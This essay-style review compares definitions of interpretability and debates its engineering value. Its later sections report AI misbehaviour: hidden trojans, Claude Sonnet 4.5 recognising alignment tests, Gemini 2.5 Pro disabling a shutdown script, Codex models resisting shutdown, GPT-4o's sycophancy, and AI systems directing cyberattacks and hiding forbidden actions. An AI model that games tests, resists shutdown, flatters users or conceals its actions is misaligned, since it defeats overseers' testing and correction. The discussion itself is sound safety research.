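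Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending that ProPublica examined, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS found this one in under a minute.

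Part of Rudin's case against explaining black boxes is that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Even close agreement doesn't show that the explanation and the model work alike. ProPublica, for example, built a linear model of COMPAS that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Her criticism is about what COMPAS computes and doesn't settle whether the results were fair to defendants.

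The logical argument works against a second model that is supposed to stand in for the first on every input, but not against every explanation, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "This applicant would have got the loan at another address" can be true of a lender's model even though nobody could rebuild the model from it. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations may leave out whatever matters. In one example, the saliency map for why an image might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a flute.

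How widely the advice applies depends on the data. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but much of that experience comes from tables of meaningful facts about people or equipment. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data improved it significantly. Rudin admits that interpretability is much harder to define for images. A model as simple as a list of three rules also could not perform the tasks that a language model does.

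### Explaining and interpreting

Contrary to what Rudin and most other researchers assume, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* that no model is too complicated to explain, because explaining something is different from understanding it. They take four established philosophical accounts of scientific explanation and argue that neural networks satisfy all of them. On one of these accounts, to explain an event is to deduce it from a set of facts that includes at least one law. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. Someone could list the value of every pixel and weight, add the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, and deduce the classification. With a million more weights, the deduction would be longer but equally valid. The actual problem with complexity is that it makes the explanation harder to understand.

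On this view, people interpret an explanation by turning it into a more understandable one. The result can cover all or part of the original explanation, apply to the whole model or to a single output, and match the original exactly or approximately. For example, the lender's formula implies that one missed payment is as bad for an applicant as having 20,000 less income. This interpretation is partial but exact. The interpretation "income is what counts" is easier to remember but only roughly right.

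This answers Krishnan better than a new list of properties would. Interpretability becomes a relation between two explanations, and people can ask whether the later one is easier to follow and how much of the earlier one it preserves. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher add that the existence of other solutions to people's problems is no reason to give up defining the term. But the definition now depends mostly on what "more understandable" means, and finding out what people understand takes the kind of experiment that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. The view also counts some very unhelpful things as explanations, such as a list of several billion weights given to an applicant who asked why the lender had refused a loan.

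### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that none of the earlier definitions tells an engineer how to design an interpretable model. Theirs compares two ways of reaching an answer. Imagine a rectangle with an input at the top left, written in the model's own terms. Along the top edge, the model turns the input into an output, and down the right-hand edge someone translates that output into the user's terms. The other route starts by going down the left-hand edge, which translates the input, and then follows the bottom edge, where the user reasons from the translated input to a conclusion. Both routes finish at the bottom right. If they give the same result for every input, mathematicians say that the diagram commutes, and Barbiero and colleagues call the model interpretable to that user. As an equation:

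τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*

Here *m* is the model, *h* is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation.

The lender's model becomes a two-input rule if every applicant has an income of 50. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the applicant has missed one payment and 0 if they have missed none, and let *x*₂ be 1 if they live in district D and 0 otherwise. The score is then 2.5 − 1.0*x*₁ − 1.2*x*₂, and the lender approves applicants who score above 1. Suppose Ana thinks the lender refuses people only if they have missed a payment *and* live in district D, while Ben thinks it refuses anyone who has missed a payment.

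| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Score | Model's decision | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 2.5 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 1, 0 | 1.5 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 0, 1 | 1.3 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 1, 1 | 0.3 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The equation holds for Ana in all four cases, so the model is fully interpretable to her. It holds for Ben in three, so Barbiero and colleagues would call the model partially interpretable to him. Interpretability therefore comes in degrees and depends on the user.

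The translation can also be wrong. If it turned both values of *x*₁ into "no missed payment", nobody could predict the decisions, because the last two rows would look identical to the user. A worse mistake, and one that is harder to notice, would be to swap the labels, so that *x*₁ appears to mean the district and *x*₂ the missed payment. Ana's rule treats the two inputs alike, so she would still predict every decision correctly but be wrong about what each input means. Researchers call this problem a reasoning shortcut. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge it and say that fixing it takes additional information about which translation is right.

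This definition is similar to simulatability but more precise. It replaces "understand" with a comparison that can turn out false, as the critics wanted. But it omits Lipton's requirement that a person can work through the model's calculations in a reasonable time, and Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation.

Checking the equation for every possible input is also difficult. Four cases are easy, but an image of 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would take around 40 trillion years. Checking a sample, such as the training data, does not guarantee that the equation holds for the rest.

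Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for models whose decisions depend on the input only through a small number of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, few enough for a person to check. They prove that, given their other definitions, a check shorter than brute force is possible only when such a compression exists along with a sound translation between the model's concepts and the user's. Having few concepts makes the last step, from concepts to decision, manageable, but someone still has to establish that the concepts carry all the information the model uses, and that the model applies "red" to the same images as the user does.

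The equation also supports Rudin's suspicion of imitation models, because the imitation must match the original and the user must be able to predict the imitation. If each holds for 90% of inputs, the user could predict the original correctly for as few as 80%.

### Proposals from 2026

A year later, four of the same researchers and several new colleagues wrote that the formal conditions for interpretability were still an open question. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues do not look for one definition that suits everyone. They start from premises about a particular kind of user and derive a definition from those. Their main example is a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, for whom an interpretable model must meet three conditions:

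- The model and the user agree about what each concept means. If the user considers an object round, so does the model.
- The concepts settle the output. If the model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background makes no difference.
- The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions can be perfectly well defined and still be useless to a person.

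The last condition restores the time limit missing from the 2025 definition. Different premises would lead to different definitions. Barbiero and colleagues also built language models to meet these conditions and found that they performed as well as equivalent opaque models. This result extends Rudin's argument to the area where it had seemed weakest.

In physics, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its scientific content. By their definition, Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with any value of the gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. Explaining a model means connecting what it has learned to existing knowledge of physics, which requires interpreting the model to some extent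 first. They adopt these definitions for their review and say it remains an open question whether the definitions are good.

The same two words now have at least three sets of meanings:

| | Explanation or explainability | Interpretation or interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rudin | A second model that imitates a black box | A model's readability under constraints that suit its field |
| Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher | An account that meets a philosophical standard of explanation, however complex | Turning an explanation into a more understandable one |
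| Gambhir and colleagues | Connecting a model to knowledge of its subject | Understanding a model's structure and how it reaches its outputs |

A full list of a network's weights and calculations counts as an explanation under the definition in the second row but not under the one in the third. Readers who see either word in a paper therefore have to check which definition the writer is using.

### What happens inside the network

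Someone can predict a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about how it works. Suppose a network adds two numbers and then doubles the sum, while a user believes that it doubles each number and then adds the results. Given 3 and 4, the network computes 7 and then 14, while the user computes 6 and 8 and then 14. The user's answer matches the network's output on every input, so the network is fully interpretable to this user by the 2025 definition.

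Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They would call the user's account behaviourally faithful, because it gives the right outputs, but not *explanatorily* faithful. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate values in the explanation to closely match the network's activations at each layer. This standard assumes that there is something definite for an explanation to match. They argue that there is, because a network that performs well on new data has picked up regularities in the world, and its internal structure already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour for researchers to extract.

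They then define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* explanations are about the neural network itself. A chatbot also includes a procedure for choosing each token from the network's probabilities, and often search tools or other programs. Explanations of that larger system don't qualify, and neither does reading the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this condition reflects how the field happened to develop. It also limits what researchers can tell the public, who deal with whole systems, and interacting models may do things that researchers wouldn't predict from studying any one model.

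*Ontic* explanations refer only to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions, even ones that help people make predictions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation gives a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

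*Causal-mechanistic* explanations trace a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. For example, "the formula subtracts 1.2 for district D, which puts this applicant below the threshold" describes a mechanism, while "the lender refuses more people from district D" describes a correlation. Correlations don't qualify as causal-mechanistic explanations because one thing can predict another without causing it, as shark attacks can predict ice cream sales. Statements of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, and general laws, such as that metals expand when heated, don't qualify either.

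*Falsifiable* explanations make predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, if a pattern of activations makes a network refuse applicants from district D, then removing the pattern should change some of those decisions. The explanation "the network refuses people it considers risky" predicts nothing unless someone can measure what the network considers risky independently of its refusals.

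The ontic condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can tell which patterns are real parts of the computation just by looking at a list of activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests for whether a pattern represents something. If a pattern supposedly stands for district D, it should carry the information, so that a simple program could read the applicant's district from it. The network should also use that information, so that deleting it makes the network worse at its task. Finally, inserting the pattern should be able to mislead the network into treating an applicant from elsewhere as a resident of D.

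The extended version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds an argument from the philosophy of science. Philosophers who believe that electrons are real often say that the success of physics would otherwise be a miracle. In the same way, it would be a strange coincidence for an explanation to predict a network's activations layer after layer and still be far from the truth. This argument is reasonable when the predictions are that good, but the paper's example is a network trained on modular arithmetic, and it notes that other explanations do less well. For large language models, researchers disagree about whether neurons or autoencoder features are the real parts, and successful predictions might not settle the question.

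The four conditions describe the kind of explanation researchers want but not its purpose. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind networks' abilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. They hope for greater assurance about how AI systems will behave and for insight into the nature of intelligence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also stress that "mechanistic" describes a method without implying that it is better, and that methods that fail their definition may be just as useful.

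### What testing can miss

The strongest reason to care about mechanism is that a model might behave well whenever anyone tests it and badly at other times. For example, the lender might replace its formula with one of two networks that gave identical answers to every test application, even though one contains the trojan that approves anyone with an income of exactly 41,337. No analysis of those answers can tell the networks apart, but their weights differ.

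More testing may still miss the trojan. If one application in a million sets it off, an auditor who tries 100,000 random applications has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A model that could detect when it was being tested might never show the behaviour to an auditor. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an unexplained model to an oracle. People can believe an oracle only for outside reasons, such as its record of being right, whereas a mechanistic explanation would let them judge the grounds for a particular answer. A model's good record may not include any application that sets off the trojan.

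The argument also applies to definitions based on prediction, because a user who can predict the honest network on every tested application can predict the dishonest one equally well there. Doshi-Velez and Kim's remark that nobody can list every way a complex system might fail supports the same conclusion.

People can also find such a rule without mechanistic *research*. A lucky test might trigger it, or the developer's records might show who added it. Rudin's approach also works where a short model is accurate enough, because anyone reading a list of three rules would notice a fourth. People can read the mechanism of such a model directly, but they have to work out the mechanism of a large network, and a partial account may cover everything except the part that contains the trojan. The argument is therefore a reason to think that knowing the mechanism would be valuable, but not that explaining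 *some* of it gives much protection.

### Faithful or readable

Any network can be explained with complete accuracy by recording every calculation between its input and output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation. It meets all four of their conditions because it is about the network, refers to real parts of it, gives every causal step and makes exact predictions. But it is far too long for a person to follow. Llama 3.3 70B performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 22,000 years to work through the record for one token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the record is a valid explanation but not a good one.

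Shorter accounts carry the opposite risk of being easy to follow but wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two groups of researchers who analysed the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid but contradictory mechanistic explanations of the same model. At least one explanation must have been wrong in some respect, even though both were clear enough for other researchers to follow and compare. Other explanations have looked plausible at first but turned out to be incomplete, or not to describe the network at all.

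Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to choose between explanations by their virtues, of which they consider three the most important. An explanation should be simple, it should predict things that nobody had observed when they came up with it, and it should be hard to vary. They illustrate the last virtue with explanations of the seasons. According to the Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone visits the underworld and her mother grieves. The myth makes a prediction, that winter arrives everywhere at once, and the prediction is false. But a storyteller could replace any of the characters and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation partly because each detail is needed. In their notation, an explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the value of

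log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc is the probability that *E* gives to the observed data and *k* is the complexity of *E*.

Like Rudin's, the formula weighs fit against complexity. But Rudin's penalty applies while the developer is still choosing the model, so it can produce one that is short enough to serve as its own explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for a better description of a network that is already trained, and there may not be one that is both short and accurate.

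A method called compact proofs makes this trade-off measurable. Researchers use their explanation of a network to write a mathematical proof that the network performs at least as well as some stated level. They then measure how high that level is and how much computation is needed to verify the proof. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both. However, a person may still understand little of a proof that a computer can check quickly.

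Choosing an explanation under the mechanistic definition still depends on people, even though the definition was meant to depend only on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less detailed explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider the possibility of "alien concepts", which a network relies on but no human could ever grasp. If important behaviour depended on many of these, faithful explanations would exist but nobody could use them. They conjecture that this is rare, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but they offer no argument for it.

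The weights of the lender's dishonest network contain the rule about 41,337, but a person could read them for years without recognising it. The summary "It approves people with high incomes and few missed payments" takes a few seconds to read. A more precise version of that summary could match the network on 999,999 of every million applications, and so score almost perfectly on any test of agreement, but still be wrong about the one application that sets off the trojan.

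## The case for grouping tools by engineering goal

An engineer who needs to find a hidden rule like that one may not care whether the tool that finds it counts as interpretability. Stephen Casper (2023) develops this attitude in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve online essays about AI safety research. He agrees with Krishnan's earlier argument that interpretability is only a means to other ends, and concludes that engineers should judge interpretability tools against every other way of reaching the same end.

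### Alice and Bob

*EIS II*, the second essay, opens with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, users discovered that one of Google's image-recognition services often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix this. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, works out which neurons and weights seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training images, notices that very few show Black people (as was true of the real data), and suggests adding more and retraining the model. This mostly fixes the problem and has no side effects.

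Casper had once planned to define an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. Bob's search through the images would qualify. But Casper then stopped caring about definitions, having decided that the word has no fundamental importance for an engineer. In place of a definition, the essay lists five findings that Casper considers to be of one type:

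| Source of the finding | Casper's example | With the lender's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A test set | The model handles 85% of the data correctly | The formula is right about 92% of past loans |
| An adversarial example | This altered input makes the model fail | Changing the address to district D turns an approval into a refusal |
| Pruning (removing weights) | Without 90% of its weights, the model performs only 2% worse | Without the district, the best formula gets 8.5% of loans wrong instead of 8% |
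| The training data | The data has a bias, so the model probably has it too | The records cover years when a large employer in D closed, so the model probably marks the district down |
| A mechanism | These neurons and weights are responsible for a behaviour | The formula subtracts 1.2 for district D |

Casper calls interpretability tools "entirely fungible" with other techniques for describing, evaluating and debugging models, meaning that people can exchange one for another without losing anything.

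### Testing the argument

Casper doesn't set the argument out formally, but it amounts to something like this:

1. Engineers study a model in order to do something, such as predict its failures, repair it or decide whether to release it.
2. To an engineer, a finding is worth as much as it contributes to such a goal.
3. Methods that few people call interpretability, such as checking the training data, can contribute to the same goals.
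4. Engineers should therefore judge all these methods by one standard.
5. Interpretability tools are therefore fungible with the others.

The parable supports only premise 3. Casper made up the outcome, and he could just as easily have made up one in which Alice wins. Suppose a dishonest developer slipped the rule about 41,337 into the lender's network and then cleaned up the training records. Bob would see nothing odd in the records, but Alice might find the rule in the weights. So the parable isn't evidence of which method usually works better. It also doesn't show that tools should be ranked by engineering goals, because it already ranks Alice and Bob by whether the model got fixed. It does undermine the assumption that more impressive research must be more useful, since a single believable exception is enough to do so.

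A reader of *EIS II* pointed out that in the real episode, Google's solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the service from labelling anything as a gorilla. This was a better solution than Alice's or Bob's if the goal was to end an offensive mistake quickly, but a poor one if the goal was a service that recognises both people and animals. Ranking tools by their goals therefore works only after someone has specified the goal, and Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people tend to want interpretability when they can't fully specify the goal.

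The contest between Alice and Bob also combines two jobs, finding what is wrong and fixing it. Alice might have been largely right about what was wrong, and her colleague's edit might have been clumsy. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper describes the value of interpretability as finding bugs and guiding their repair. A tool can be good at one of these and bad at the other. Bob also had the training data, which an outside auditor may never see.

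Premise 2 is plausible for engineers, but other people have other goals. In the same interview, Casper mentions that interpretability tools could help establish legal accountability, but doubts this is the kind of use that "saves us all someday". A court might need to know why the lender refused an applicant even after the lender had replaced the model. The argument can include the court's question as another goal, but then the standard is no longer purely an engineer's.

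The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. A common standard makes tools comparable but not interchangeable, just as a hammer and a ladder can be compared by price but can't do the same job. In the lender's case, the last four findings in the table all help show whether an applicant's address affects the decision, while the 92% doesn't. If the question is whether to trust the model with next year's applications, the 92% may matter most. Whether one tool can replace another therefore depends on the purpose. Casper's practical advice still holds, because engineers only need to compare tools to follow it.

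### Where the category ends

One reader asked Casper for examples of alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend, that would not count as interpretability. Casper replied that most alignment research is interchangeable with interpretability work, but that most work on "outer alignment", the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people really want, is different enough not to count. So Casper keeps a boundary, roughly between finding out about a model and deciding what it ought to do.

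Readers learn very little about a piece of research from a category that broad. Casper can accept this because the word "interpretability" no longer matters to the argument. It matters more to a regulator who requires lenders to use interpretable models and must then decide whether a good test score is enough.

Casper also expects the objection that mechanistic interpretability deserves its own category because it could catch a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm. *EIS II* grants that such deception is probably a big concern, but replies that AI could cause immense harm without it and that other methods could also deal with it. Elsewhere in the series, Casper recommends disturbing a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave well regardless. This might remove a hidden rule that nobody has found, which would protect the lender's customers. But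 the lender would never learn that someone had planted the rule, so this training is a poor substitute for an investigation.

### Grading on a curve

Casper warns against grading different kinds of solution on different curves, because the best of a weak group would still score well. If reviewers compare Alice's paper only with other papers about neurons, they may give her five types of evidence top marks, even though someone with no knowledge of networks fixed the model.

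Later in the series, Casper uses a neuron in an image classifier to show what researchers should do instead. Suppose a researcher generates a picture of what the neuron responds to, and it looks like a dog. This suggests a hypothesis, but Casper complains that many papers treat it as a conclusion. If the neuron then responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, the evidence is better but still weak, because the neuron might be doing something more complicated that correlates with dogs. Casper is satisfied only when removing the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, without making it worse at anything else.

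More generally, Casper wants a tool to help people or programs predict how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with something simpler that does the same job. In a small check of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, he found four accepted papers with "interpretability" in their titles and judged that none of them tested its methods in a way an engineer would find compelling. Four papers are too few to represent the field, and one was theoretical and didn't set out to offer a tool.

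The dog experiment shows that Casper's standard is less purely practical than it sounds. A classifier that can't recognise dogs has no practical use, but the experiment is valuable because it could have shown that the interpretation was wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a very similar deletion test to decide whether a pattern of activations represents something, so researchers who want useful findings will often run the same experiments as those who want true ones.

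Another reader of *EIS II* defended separate curves by comparing interpretability to early electric cars. These were worse than petrol cars in every respect except theoretical promise, but people judged them separately and kept developing them, and most people are now impressed by the results. The reader admitted that a consumer market is not much like a set of engineers' tools. Still, a delivery company could have been right to buy petrol vans while an investor was right to fund batteries. The parable treats these two decisions, which technology to use now and which to develop, as one.

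But the investor would have wanted to know how far behind electric cars were in range and price, and whether the gap was closing. That requires measuring both kinds of car on the same scale. Researchers can likewise compare a young method with the best alternative, record that it did worse, and keep working on it. Casper allows for this by asking only that practical approaches *eventually* help people design, develop or deploy models.

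### A reply to sceptics

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field against several complaints. One is that engineering depends on concrete results, not on anything as nebulous as understanding. Potts compares this to structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind shear. Potts also answers the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved any models by giving examples. In 2013, two researchers used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for a rival type of network.

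Potts also argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that even informal analysis is interpretability work. Casper defines interpretability about as broadly, but groups informal checks with circuits to show that interpretability isn't special, whereas Potts uses the broad definition to give interpretability credit for those innovations. Under a definition this broad, any fix to the model in the parable counts as a success for interpretability, whoever makes it.

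Potts concedes far more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, worked out the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or traced the behaviour to particular weights. Potts therefore had no safety success to cite in August 2025. But by the broad definition, the informal analysis should have counted as one. The concession makes sense only if "interpretability" again means the study of a model's internals.

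Potts also describes a plan for someone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks. In the near term, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs to attack the model and expose its weaknesses. Potts would invest in interpretability too, partly to prepare for when such tests begin to fail. Casper could agree with the whole plan, because Potts chooses each tool for what it can do.

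### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They thanked Casper, among others, for making many of the same points earlier.

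Their leading example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. They derived the list from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it to make the model less aware of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

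The researchers did not need a full account of how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the pair of prompts, despite years of work on them. The 8% figure needs some caution because, if the numbers also encoded something related to bad behaviour, subtracting them could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here.

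The team calls this kind of problem a proxy task. It has a measurable result on today's models and stands in for a goal involving future ones, in this case testing models that know they are being tested. The team came to value proxy tasks after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a few features. This measure improved, but nobody knew what a given amount of error implied about how useful the autoencoder was. Trying autoencoders on practical tasks was much more informative, and the results led the team to give autoencoders a lower priority. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only caught models writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss any serious deception.

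Bob would approve of the team's rule of starting with the simplest method. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a list of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both complete the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, so they never examined its activations. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may explain Gemini's behaviour but not that of every model that resists shutdown.

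Google DeepMind sorts research by its methods and its purpose:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box methods | Mechanistic interpretability | Use of model internals, as in steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Black-box methods | Black-box interpretability, as in reading Gemini's reasoning | Standard machine learning |

The team used to focus on the top left box and now works in every box except the bottom right. Bob was doing interpretability by these definitions, since he explained the model's mistakes without examining its internals. The team says it doesn't much care what people call its work, which is close to Casper's attitude. But it still separates its work from standard machine learning and chooses problems that suit the skills of interpretability researchers, such as handling a model's internals and testing rival explanations. Having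 those skills gives the team a reason to prefer such problems, though Casper's argument gives engineers in general no reason to do so.

### The defence of curiosity

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, responds to the DeepMind article with the story of Galileo's telescope (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which Bau considers admirably pragmatic work. In 1609, Galileo ground Murano glass into telescope lenses and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. He used the telescope to show Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and discovered moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a similar opportunity to ask what thinking is, because it is a second example of intelligence and they can take it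 apart.

We can't infer from one famous success how often curiosity succeeds, or from Casper's parable how often simple methods work best. A reader also objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to inform the great debates of his time. Bau agreed and added context about the debate over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The revised story is closer to Google DeepMind's position that a proxy task can be simply a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong. Bau and Google DeepMind still disagree about whether a question also needs a foreseeable use.

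Bau's essay raises a different problem for Casper's second premise. Bau divides interpretability research into catching deceptive models, helping people understand more, and answering scientific questions, and considers helping people understand the most important. He recommends a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The grandmasters learned something, but nobody designed, developed or deployed a model any better as a result. The study achieved little by Casper's standard, which is a good reason to treat it as a standard for engineers, not for the whole field.

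A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more forcefully for curiosity, saying that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. The commenter added that they might have achieved much less if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right if breakthroughs are rare but matter enormously.

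The team at Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team wants some researchers in the field to continue this work, but suspects that too many already do it because they enjoy it most. It admits it can't easily tell how many are still pursuing complete reverse-engineering. As a safeguard, the team limits the time it spends on its own undirected research, ideally to two weeks, after which researchers look for a proxy task and decide deliberately whether to continue.

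The Claude Sonnet 4.5 project is the main example in favour of the pragmatic approach, but it began with curiosity. Someone on Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the useful result came later. The team prefers to explore freely and use objective tasks as a final check. Google DeepMind thinks free exploration works unusually well for this team because it has good judgement and early access to new models, which few other researchers have.

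### Actionability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for the whole field. They call research interpretability-oriented if it aims to explain or analyse an AI model, and *actionable* if it also produces insights that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made. For example, if the lender's engineers remove the district term because someone read the −1.2 in the formula, reading the formula was actionable. If an auditor's figures on approval rates had already persuaded them to remove it, reading the formula was not actionable, at least for that decision.

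Orgad and colleagues describe actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that specified exactly which weights to change would be very concrete, but would have no validation until somebody tried the change.

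Some research that scores low on both dimensions turns out to matter later. A 2021 paper proposed that certain layers in a language model work like a memory, matching patterns in the text to stored associations. It recommended no action. Other researchers then used the idea to develop ways of editing the facts in a model, and Orgad and colleagues score the editing work highly on both dimensions. Anyone who had judged the 2021 paper by its actionability when it came out would have underrated it. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say they do not disagree with Bau. They want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible, but not to demand immediate uses from every project.

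Their checklist has six steps: choose a specific problem, identify who could act on the findings, propose concrete actions, test those actions, use realistic models and data, and measure success by practical results. For the last step, a method should beat standard alternatives such as rewriting the prompt or training the model further. It should also work in other settings, leave the model's unrelated abilities intact and give explanations that the intended audience can use. Alice would have discovered the damage to gorilla recognition herself if she had tested her proposal, and comparing it with the standard alternatives might have led her to Bob's solution.

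Orgad and colleagues call it "grading on a curve" when researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another, which is essentially Casper's complaint. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. It's hard to generalize from this figure to the field, because people who submit to such a workshop are probably more interested in practical uses than most researchers, but its reviewers were also more likely to look for them.

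Casper denies that mechanistic methods are uniquely important for safety, whereas Orgad and colleagues name five areas, including alignment, in which interpretability has "unique leverage". They argue that alignment depends on what a model is trying to achieve, which nobody can fully establish without interpretability. The trojan example gives this view some support, since behavioural tests can miss a hidden rule. But interpretability may not be able to establish alignment either. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is still largely an unsolved problem, even when anyone can inspect the model's weights.

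### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science, including research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

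The agreement between these researchers shouldn't be counted as three independent confirmations of Casper's argument. Google DeepMind thanked Casper, Lindsey and Bau for comments on drafts of its article, and one of Orgad's co-authors works at the company. Anthropic also had its own reasons for agreeing, because Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and computer systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act, and Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability.

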